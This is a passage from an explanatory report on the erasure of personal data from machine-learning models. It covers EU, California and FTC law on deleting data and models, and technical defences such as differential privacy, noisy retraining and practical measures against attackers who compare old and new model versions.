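These duties do not apply to weights that contain no personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models contain none, because they store fragments of words and the statistical relations between them rather than information about individuals. On that view, Alice could complain about the training dataset or a particular answer, but not about the stored model.

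Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, declined to give models a general exemption. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators should therefore decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

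- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The test is demanding because it must hold "for any data subject". An average alone would reveal little about the people most at risk, since averages hid the exposure of strongly memorised records in tests by Naderloui and colleagues. The EDPB also expects more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use, and warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

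The opinion's examples of such attacks include membership inference and reconstruction but not a comparison of two versions. However, under the opinion, regulators should also consider what additional information a person may have and how much time and money it would take to get it. For someone who downloaded the original model, the old weights are additional information that costs nothing. In the experiment with invented medical notes, the new model revealed nothing by itself but helped an attacker who still had the old one. A test of the new model alone would have missed this, so a provider that has published two versions should have to test them together. This requirement is an inference from the opinion's general criteria, and a regulator could read them more narrowly.

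A September 2025 ruling supports considering who holds data when deciding whether they are personal. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU banking authority had given a consultancy people's comments labelled with code numbers, but not the key linking those numbers to names. The Court of Justice held that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that reflect this ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, as a result, one dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The consultation on the draft was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final version is to replace a 2014 opinion.

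Under this approach, the new salary total in Alice's case could be anonymous for someone who arrives after the deletion but personal data for Dan, who saved the old total. The opinion's test also requires a provider that has destroyed its old weights to consider what other people can learn about Alice from the new ones, even if the provider can no longer learn anything about her itself.

### When one company passes a model to another

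The EDPB discusses a developer that unlawfully trains a model whose weights still contain personal data, then gives it to another company. Each company is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. Depending on the circumstances, Article 19 may require the developer to notify the company that uses the model. The EDPB doesn't extend this example to a model published for anyone to download.

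The receiving company must make its own checks before using the model. It should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement, and it should check more thoroughly when the use is riskier. A hospital that deploys a downloaded model therefore cannot rely on the developer's assurances alone. If a regulator has publicly condemned the original version, the hospital will find it hard to claim that it did not know.

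Regulators can order a controller to erase part or all of a dataset, or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate. They may consider whether the controller could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. The opinion mentions unlearning only as a voluntary safeguard, suggesting that people could report when a model has reproduced their data so that the developer can try out suitable unlearning techniques. It does not explain whether Article 17 requires a developer to unlearn a record, or how close the result would have to be to a retrained model.

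### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The EU is negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR. Under the European Commission's proposal, sensitive data such as health information could in some cases remain in AI systems if removing it took disproportionate effort, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The developer would have to keep such data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that there is little practical guidance on how to erase such data from a trained model.

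The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text, the exception would cover only sensitive data that ended up in the training data incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching others. The definition of personal data would not change. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position before February 2027.

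The fallback suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can filter every answer. It does not work for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and has whatever the weights contain. If legislators adopt this rule, a closed service might be able to keep a model that an open-weight developer would have to retrain or stop distributing.

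The member states would also make explicit that companies may use personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would let companies' commercial interests generally override people's rights, and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick, by contrast, expects that the two would still have to be weighed against each other. If noyb is right, fewer people could demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, and more would have to rely on their right to object.

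### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. That right does not cover personal details in training data that a developer scraped from someone else's website. The act also excludes much publicly available information. It applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so a hobbyist like Rijgersberg would not normally be covered.

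A business that accepts a request must delete the information and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. It must also notify every third party to which it sold or "shared" the information, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. Under the state's regulations, a business that claims this exception must give the consumer a detailed explanation.

Under the act, "sharing" means disclosing information for targeted advertising across websites, and a sale requires money or something else of value. A developer that lets people download a model for free may therefore have no duty to notify them, but a company that sells the same model under licence probably has to notify its customers if the weights contain the person's information.

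California's Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024 and in effect since 1 January 2025, addresses that last condition. It amends the definition of personal information to say that such information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This settles in principle a question that the EDPB leaves to case-by-case assessment, but the two rules use different criteria. California's wording refers to what a system can output. A model might never reproduce Alice's record in an answer and still reveal it to someone who compares its weights with an older version, and it is unclear whether the amendment covers such a model.

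California is also more lenient about backups. A business may leave information it has been asked to delete in an archived or backup system until it restores that system to active use, next accesses it, or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. Old weights in a backup can therefore stay there for years, but a provider that restores them after a faulty update must carry out the postponed deletion. To do that, it needs the record of past deletions that a safe rollback requires anyway.

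### Orders to destroy models

US law offers another route to deletion, though individuals cannot use it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has required companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Its best-known order concerns Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever and also did business as Paravision, a facial recognition company.

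The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete three kinds of material. Within 30 days, the company had to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to destroy the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from users' images without their express consent, along with all "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

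This definition depends on how a model was made. An approximately unlearned model starts from the original weights, so Everalbum would have developed it partly with the users' faces, however small ε was. A model retrained from scratch on other data would fall outside the definition, even if its weights were identical to the unlearned model's. Because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability compares only the resulting models, a provider cannot rely on it to satisfy an order like this one.

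The order binds Everalbum, its successors, its staff and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them who has received actual notice of it. Everalbum had to give copies of the order to its managers, to staff responsible for the matter and to any successor company. It did not have to notify customers who had obtained a facial recognition model, and a customer acting independently is not obviously bound by the order.

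Under its settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the agency could inspect records and interview staff. The company also had to submit a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The sworn statement cannot prove that no copy remains, but whoever signs it can be prosecuted for lying.

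According to JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction". Earlier settlements had cost Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let both companies keep the algorithms they had built with the data. Two later orders applied the same requirement to children's data and to surveillance in shops.

| Case | Material to be deleted | Duty to tell third parties |
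|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Deactivated users' photos and videos, face data derived without consent, and models built with users' biometric information | None |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Data collected from children under 13 without parental consent, and algorithms derived from them | None in the FTC's announcement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from the company's facial recognition system, and algorithms or other products developed with them | The company had to direct third parties to delete them too |

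WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had offered a weight-loss app for children through its subsidiary Kurbo. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and had wrongly flagged customers. The FTC's order against Rite Aid shows that a regulator can extend deletion beyond the company that broke the rules, but Rite Aid could only direct third parties that it knew about. The FTC could not have reached the anonymous downloaders of an open-weight model this way.

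### Duties to preserve evidence

A company that expects a lawsuit in the United States usually has to preserve relevant evidence, which can conflict with deletion. Suppose a novelist sues a developer because its model reproduces her book. If the developer removes the book from the model and destroys the old weights, it may destroy the best evidence of what the model had memorised.

In the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve and separate the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order expressly covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws would have required it to delete. When a user deleted a conversation, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI kept it for the litigation. OpenAI objected to the order, but the district judge upheld it in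 June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, although OpenAI had to retain what it had already preserved.

The order concerned logs and did not require OpenAI to keep any weights. But logs contain a model's old answers, and some of the attacks described earlier need nothing else from the original version. Keeping the logs apart from the company's ordinary systems reduces the risk of such attacks but does not remove it.

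European law more tightly limits what a company can keep under an American court order. Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets a controller keep data to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A company facing an American order would have to rely on the separate exception for legal claims, and could keep only the data needed for those claims.

The FTC's order against Everalbum shows how to limit the conflict. The company could keep material it would otherwise have had to destroy if another legal duty required it, including a duty to preserve evidence. It then had to describe the material to the FTC and identify the duty. Within 30 days of that duty ending, it had to swear that it had destroyed the material.

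### The private downloader

Suppose Dan is a private person who keeps the old weights on his laptop and experiments with them in his spare time. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so Alice cannot use Article 17 against him. The provider may have to notify him as a recipient under Article 19, but the notice would not oblige him to delete anything. He also has no duty under California's act, because he is not a business.

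If Dan uploads the model for others or uses it in his business, and the weights contain Alice's data, he becomes a controller, and both Alice and a regulator can require him to erase the weights. On uploading, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under an earlier data protection law, that publishing personal data on a website for an unlimited audience was not a household activity. Alice still has to find out who Dan is, and if he lives outside the EU, the regulation generally covers him only if he offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

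The provider might have a contractual right against a user who keeps a copy, depending on the licence. Mistral 7B, on which GEITje was built, came under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable for users who follow its terms. Under the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, users are to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but they need not erase the old one. Meta's licence for Llama 2 requires deletion only after Meta ends the agreement because the user broke its terms.

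A developer could write a stricter licence that requires users to delete an old version whenever the developer announces a replacement. The developer would then have a claim against people who accepted the terms, and the licence could require them to impose the same terms on anyone who receives a modified version. The developer still could not see who had kept a file. A person who got the model from an unofficial mirror might never have agreed to the licence, although copyright law could give the developer another argument against them.

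Owners of copyright in the training data can also take action, as BREIN did against the makers of Dutch models. They can most easily pursue people who distribute a model. Whether they could make Dan delete a private copy depends on national law and on whether the weights count as a copy of the work. Alice usually has no copyright in the facts in her record, so she cannot rely on copyright law. As long as Dan keeps the file to himself, she will rarely find anyone with both the legal right and the practical means to make him delete it.

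## Defences and what they cost

Alice can rarely make Dan delete his copy of the model, so her protection depends mostly on what the provider does before Dan downloads anything. The provider can limit what each release reveals, keep attackers from getting a second version, or destroy the copies in its own storage. Differential privacy, which limits what each release reveals, is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee against someone who already holds both versions, but it tends to reduce accuracy the most.

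### How privacy losses add up

Suppose a provider trains every release with differential privacy at ε = 0.5. Bob never asks for deletion, so both the old and the new model learn from his record. His record can change the probability of any particular old model by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and the same goes for the new one. If the two training runs draw their noise independently, the factors multiply:

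$$e^{0.5}\cdot e^{0.5}=e^{1}\approx 2.72.$$

Together, the two releases therefore satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, and any δs add up as well. An attacker who starts with even odds that Bob's record is in the data can become at most 62% sure from one release and 73% sure from both. After ten releases, ε is 5 and the attacker can reach 99.3%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Simple addition overstates the privacy loss when there are many releases with a small ε. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10, but a tighter formula gives about 1.8 if δ is increased by one in a million.

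Alice, who leaves after the first release, can be better protected than Bob. If the provider retrains from scratch with fresh noise, and nobody else's request depended on her data, the new model contains nothing about her, so her privacy loss stays within ε = 0.5 even if Dan compares the two versions. Privacy loss grows for the people who stay, because each deletion leads to another release trained on their data.

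Faster deletion methods can take away Alice's advantage, because they start from a model that learned from her record. *Descent-to-Delete* limits this loss by adding fresh noise before every release. Each published model is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and according to the paper, the outputs before and after a deletion are together (2ε, 2δ)-private.

This result depends on the fresh noise. Suppose a model has a single weight, whose best value is 10 with Alice's record and 9 without it. The provider draws noise of 2.4 and publishes 12.4. If it then deletes Alice's record by adding the calculated change of −1 to the published weight, it publishes 11.4. Dan subtracts and gets exactly 1, because the noise cancels out. If the provider draws new noise of −1.7 for the deletion, it publishes 7.3, and Dan learns little from the difference of 5.1. *Descent-to-Delete* points out that the Newton-step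 method of Guo and colleagues has this weakness, because it randomises the training but not the deletion.

The noise reduces accuracy. For a fixed number of steps, the paper's bound on the extra error is proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of records. To bring the pair of releases back from 2ε to ε, the provider has to halve the ε used for each release, which quadruples the bound. Doubling the number of records would return the bound to its original value.

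### Deleting with noisy gradient descent

Chourasia and Shah avoid secret weights by adding noise at every training step instead of only at the end. Each step is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L_D(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma z_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_D$ the average error on the current data plus a penalty on large weights, $\sigma$ the noise level and $z_k$ fresh random noise. When Alice leaves, the provider takes the last published model, runs more of these steps on the remaining data and publishes the result. Each step shrinks what is left of her record's influence and covers it with new noise.

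The number of steps needed for a deletion is

$$K\;\ge\;4\kappa\,\log\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{dd}}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda+\beta}{\lambda}.$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dd}}$ limit what a model reveals about current and deleted records, respectively, measured in Rényi divergence. $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the error. The limit for deleted records starts at $\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}$, because the old model never revealed more than that, and shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $4\kappa$ steps. With $\kappa = 5$, $\varepsilon_{\text{dp}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dd}} = 0.1$, the formula gives 46.05, so the provider needs 47 steps. With a much weaker penalty that makes $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the provider needs 9,211 steps.

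The theorem's accuracy guarantee requires more steps than its deletion guarantee. For κ = 5, it requires at least 65 steps, no matter how few records are deleted. By the same theorem, retraining a model with 1,000 weights on a million records would take 373 steps (for Rényi divergence of order 2), so a deletion takes about a sixth as many steps as retraining.

The limit is 0.1 for someone who arrives after the deletion and sees only the new model, but 1 for Dan, who has both versions. The 47 steps do not protect Alice from Dan, but he learns nothing more about her from the new model, because the provider calculated it from the published old model and other people's records.

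These results require a convex, smooth error and a limit on how strongly any record can influence the weights. Logistic regression with a penalty can meet these conditions, but a large language model's error is far from convex. Chourasia and Shah also prove a theorem for non-convex errors, in which a deletion saves at least on the order of $d\cdot n$ gradient calculations for a model with $d$ weights trained on $n$ records. A deletion cannot save more computation than retraining requires, so the theorem implies that retraining takes at least on the order of one pass over the data for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, that means billions of passes, while developers of large language models typically make only a few.

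### Leaving the model alone

A provider can also avoid creating a second version of the model, which leaves Dan with nothing to compare. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that a provider that trains with differential privacy and then deletes the dataset can ignore deletion requests and still satisfy deletion as control, with the same ε and δ as the training. Alice's record hardly affected the model, so the model could plausibly have been trained without it.

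The provider gives up the dataset, so it cannot use those records to fix or improve the model later. Cohen, Smith and colleagues extend the result to models that keep learning from new people. This requires a stricter form of privacy that covers both the sequence of releases and what the provider stores. Accuracy then does not depend on how many people leave, whereas other unlearning methods usually lose accuracy as deletions accumulate.

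The limit set by differential privacy weakens when many people leave. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe a stricter version in which ε is small enough for a joint limit to cover everyone who leaves. A joint limit of 1 for a thousand people requires an individual ε of 0.001, which few useful models could achieve.

### Privacy over a whole series of releases

No definition of deletion in the earlier comparison both required an up-to-date model and limited what Dan could learn from two versions. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two requirements. Differential privacy must hold for the whole series of releases together. Also, if two histories leave the same data from some day onwards, all answers from that day on must have the same joint distribution. This would rule out the stored bit about Omar's diabetes, which leaked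 slowly over many releases.

For counts and sums, a provider can meet both demands with a moderate loss of accuracy. Suppose a clinic publishes its number of diabetic patients on 1,024 consecutive days. If it drew fresh noise every day and wanted a total ε of 1, each release could use only 1/1,024 of that, and the typical error would be about 1,450 patients. Instead, the clinic can draw one noise value for each day, each pair of days, each block of four, and so on up to all 1,024. On day 13, it splits the days so far into blocks of eight, four and one, and adds the noise values for those three blocks to the current count.

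Suppose Bob is in the data from day 5 to day 900. Without him, the published numbers would be the same if the noise had been one higher for every block containing day 5 and one lower for every block containing day 901. Each day belongs to 11 blocks, so at most 22 noise values need to change, rather than 896, one for each day he is in the data. The typical error is then at most about 103 patients. A deletion does not affect the noise, because the noise never depended on the data.

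Kaplan and colleagues get similar results for histograms and some forms of clustering, but they also prove that requiring an algorithm both to be private and to leave no trace of deleted records can force larger errors than requiring privacy alone. Their example is counting the distinct values in a dataset, such as the different diagnoses among a clinic's patients. An algorithm that only has to be private can track how much the data have changed and add little noise when nobody leaves. But that tally preserves a trace of deleted records, so an algorithm that has to meet both requirements can't keep it. Its error must then grow at least in proportion to the fourth root of the number of releases, even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

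Some tasks require a large loss of accuracy even without that demand. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe one in which the provider publishes how many of $n$ products have a number of buyers that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The provider can publish this once with ε = 0.1 and an error of about 10. An attacker can exploit repeated publication if it controls many records, the number of these for each product is a multiple of 3, and the secret records add at most one buyer per product. The attacker picks some products and withdraws two records for each. The published number then shows how many of these products are in the secret data. Withdrawing a third record for each resets the count for the next question. After enough questions, the attacker can reconstruct the secret data unless the error is at least on the order of $\sqrt n$, or roughly 100 for 10,000 products.

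Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore propose a less demanding goal, which protects only the people whose data remains. An attacker who sees the first model and then requests deletions must learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted values reveal. Exact salary totals meet this requirement, because the new total is the old one minus Alice's salary. This protects Bob without added noise, but Dan still learns what Alice earned.

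### Hiding deletions in a model's answers

The 2021 study that first compared models' answers before and after a deletion also tested four defences. The table shows the attack's scores against a logistic regression trained on the New York check-ins. Guessing would score 50%.

| Defence | Attack score |
|---|---|
| None | 96.9% |
| Publish only the three highest probabilities | 96.2% |
| Publish only the highest probability | 94.8% |
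| Temperature scaling | 61.0% |
| Publish only the predicted label | 54.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 51.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 50.0% |

At ε = 4.64, the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 100, so the defence did much better in the test than the guarantee requires. A stronger attack might be more successful than the one tested. Publishing only labels works because removing one record rarely changes the predicted class, but an attacker can sometimes estimate the hidden probabilities by querying many slightly altered inputs.

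Temperature scaling is probably a weaker defence than its test result suggests, because the attack in the test did not try to reverse it. The method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme. An attacker who knows or guesses the constant can reverse the scaling, apart from rounding, by taking logarithms of the ratios between probabilities and multiplying by the constant.

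Later tests on neural networks found the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy. *Dual-View Inference Attack* reports that differential privacy stopped its attack on retained records but might make the model unusable. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* compared three defences: returning only labels, differential privacy, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. All three weakened its attack, and dropout best balanced privacy with accuracy. This fits the attack's dependence on overfitting, but dropout doesn't guarantee privacy.

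### Disguising the difference between weights

Hu and colleagues tested three ways for a developer to alter an unlearned model before uploading it to a host. The developer can add noise to the deletion step, set the smallest weights to zero (pruning), or fine-tune the model on 100 additional images. The table shows averages for reconstructions of 100 deleted CIFAR-10 images. As before, a reconstruction counts as blurred if its LPIPS distance is above 0.5.

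| Defence | Strength | LPIPS distance | Accuracy relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Noise | 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Noise | 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Pruning | 70% of weights | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pruning | 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

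The paper concludes that all three defences (pruning, noise and fine-tuning) work but heavily reduce the model's usefulness. Its figures support this only for pruning. Noise never reached the threshold, while fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005 exceeded it and made the model more accurate. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the best of the three, though the attacker in this test did not try to account for it. After fine-tuning, the weight difference also contains traces of the 100 additional images, so those images should not be private.

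In *UnlearnShield*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first defence designed for this attack. The attack relies on the direction of the difference between the original and new weights, so the defender adds a change to the new weights that turns the difference in another direction. An optimisation program takes about 0.4 seconds to find a change that does this while staying small and hardly affecting the model's answer for the deleted image.

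On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the average LPIPS distance from 0.014 to 0.218 and lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.2%. Five older techniques gave distances between 0.019 and 0.099, and the one that added plain noise reduced the model's accuracy to chance. An attacker who knew about the defence got slightly better images, with a distance of 0.189. All these distances are well below the threshold of 0.5, but the two papers' scores may not be comparable because their undefended reconstructions differ so much.

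UnlearnShield does not hide that a record was deleted. A membership test scored 0.121 without the defence and 0.123 with it. If this score is an AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing, an attacker who reversed every prediction would score about 0.88. The defence also has to run before the attacker gets the new weights, so a host that carries out the deletion itself can keep a copy of those weights from before the defence alters them.

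Few other defences directly address attackers with access to two versions of the model. In their November 2026 overview, Li and colleagues name two approaches, removing data from a model's internal representations and auditing how its output probabilities change. *CRFU* (2025) uses the first approach against attackers who compare the two versions' answers. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the developer protects the data before training, for example with differential privacy, and the protection carries over to the model after unlearning. That guarantee does not by itself limit what an earlier version reveals.

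### Language models

Wu and colleagues tested two defences against their attack on deleted texts, using Phi-1.5 and the news articles. They first mixed unrelated texts into the retraining, hoping to blur the difference between the two models. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text more than doubled the computation, but extraction fell only slightly and stayed well above what the old model revealed on its own. Unrelated texts on law or physics hardly affect how the models continue the opening of a deleted article.

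The other defence was to add random noise to each step of the retraining. The noise level had to exceed 0.4 before an attacker with both models did about as badly as one with only the old model. At those levels, the new model was barely better on the retained texts than the public model that the provider had originally fine-tuned.

Even then, the noise removes only the added leakage. The original model still completes about 10% of the deleted articles because it was trained without noise. A provider that wants to limit both kinds of leakage has to train the original model privately too, before it knows whether anyone will ask for deletion.

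### Practical measures

Providers can also make attacks harder through how they run a service. These measures give no limit like ε, but most don't change the model's accuracy.

| Measure | Stops or hinders | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Delete in batches | Users and hosts trying to isolate one record | Requesters who fill a batch with their own records; attackers who know how a deleted text begins |
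| Return less detailed answers | Ordinary and requesting users | Developers, hosts and downloaders, who can calculate full answers from the weights |
| Retire the old endpoint | Users who arrive after the deletion | Users with saved answers; anyone with the old weights |
| Host the model instead of releasing weights | Would-be downloaders | Users with saved answers; the developer and host |
| Let checkpoints expire | Staff, thieves and courts that look after the expiry date | The same parties before that date; outsiders with copies |
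| Destroy backup keys | Anyone who later finds the backup | Anyone with an unencrypted copy or another copy of the key |

Batching deletions hides each record among others and reduces the number of releases, which slows the growth of ε in a privately trained service. In the 2021 study, replacing ten records with new ones hindered the attack less (a score of 94.0%) than deleting ten without replacement (84.2%), for no obvious reason.

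A batch protects Alice only if it includes other people whose data the attacker doesn't know. If nine colluding colleagues request deletion along with her and the salary total falls by 511,000, they can subtract their own salaries, which add up to 460,000, and learn that hers is 51,000. Waiting for a larger batch also keeps her data in use for longer. Chourasia and Shah put the typical deadline for erasure at about a month, so a small clinic that receives one request a month would have batches of one.

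Less detailed answers are less useful to customers. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis is 51% or 99% likely, and a label does not show this. Hu and colleagues suggest returning only labels to defend against their attack, which infers the class of deleted records, but they did not test this defence and warn that better attacks may get around it. The provider also has to hide the probabilities from the first release, since otherwise a user may already have saved the old model's.

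If a provider retires the old model's endpoint (the address to which customers' software sends queries) without notice, attackers have less time to save the model's answers, but customers cannot test the new model first. If the provider updates its servers one by one, both versions answer queries during the changeover. Some attacks do not need the old version. In one such attack from *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, someone with the new model's weights trains small models on known classes and compares their final layers with the new model's to find out which class is missing.

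Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights prevents copies from spreading as GEITje's did. The developer has to pay for servers, and users cannot run the model offline, inspect its weights or build their own versions freely. Users also have to send their queries to the host, which creates new personal data in its logs. Hosting is not possible in federated learning, because clients need the weights. Other developers have to choose it before they first release the weights.

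The simplest rule for stored copies is an expiry date. If a provider erases every checkpoint and backup after 30 days, the last copy affected by a deletion on 1 June disappears by 1 July, even if nobody remembers where it was. But the provider can no longer reproduce an old decision or return to a version from the spring, and the rule also erases saved weights that SISA could have kept. A court order to preserve evidence suspends the rule while the order is in force.

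The training data are harder to discard. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* cites a proof that for some simple models, including linear classifiers, exact unlearning requires the provider to store the whole dataset. A provider that wants to offer exact unlearning may therefore have to keep the records of everyone who hasn't asked for deletion. The paper proposes building models that depend on fewer records.

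Destroying keys helps with backups that are hard to find or overwrite, such as tapes in another building. The provider encrypts each backup as it is made and stores the key outside the backups. To delete a backup, the provider erases its key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including any that a thief has already taken, provided the encryption holds. Each model version needs its own key, because if one key protects everything, the provider cannot make the old weights unreadable without losing all its other backups too.
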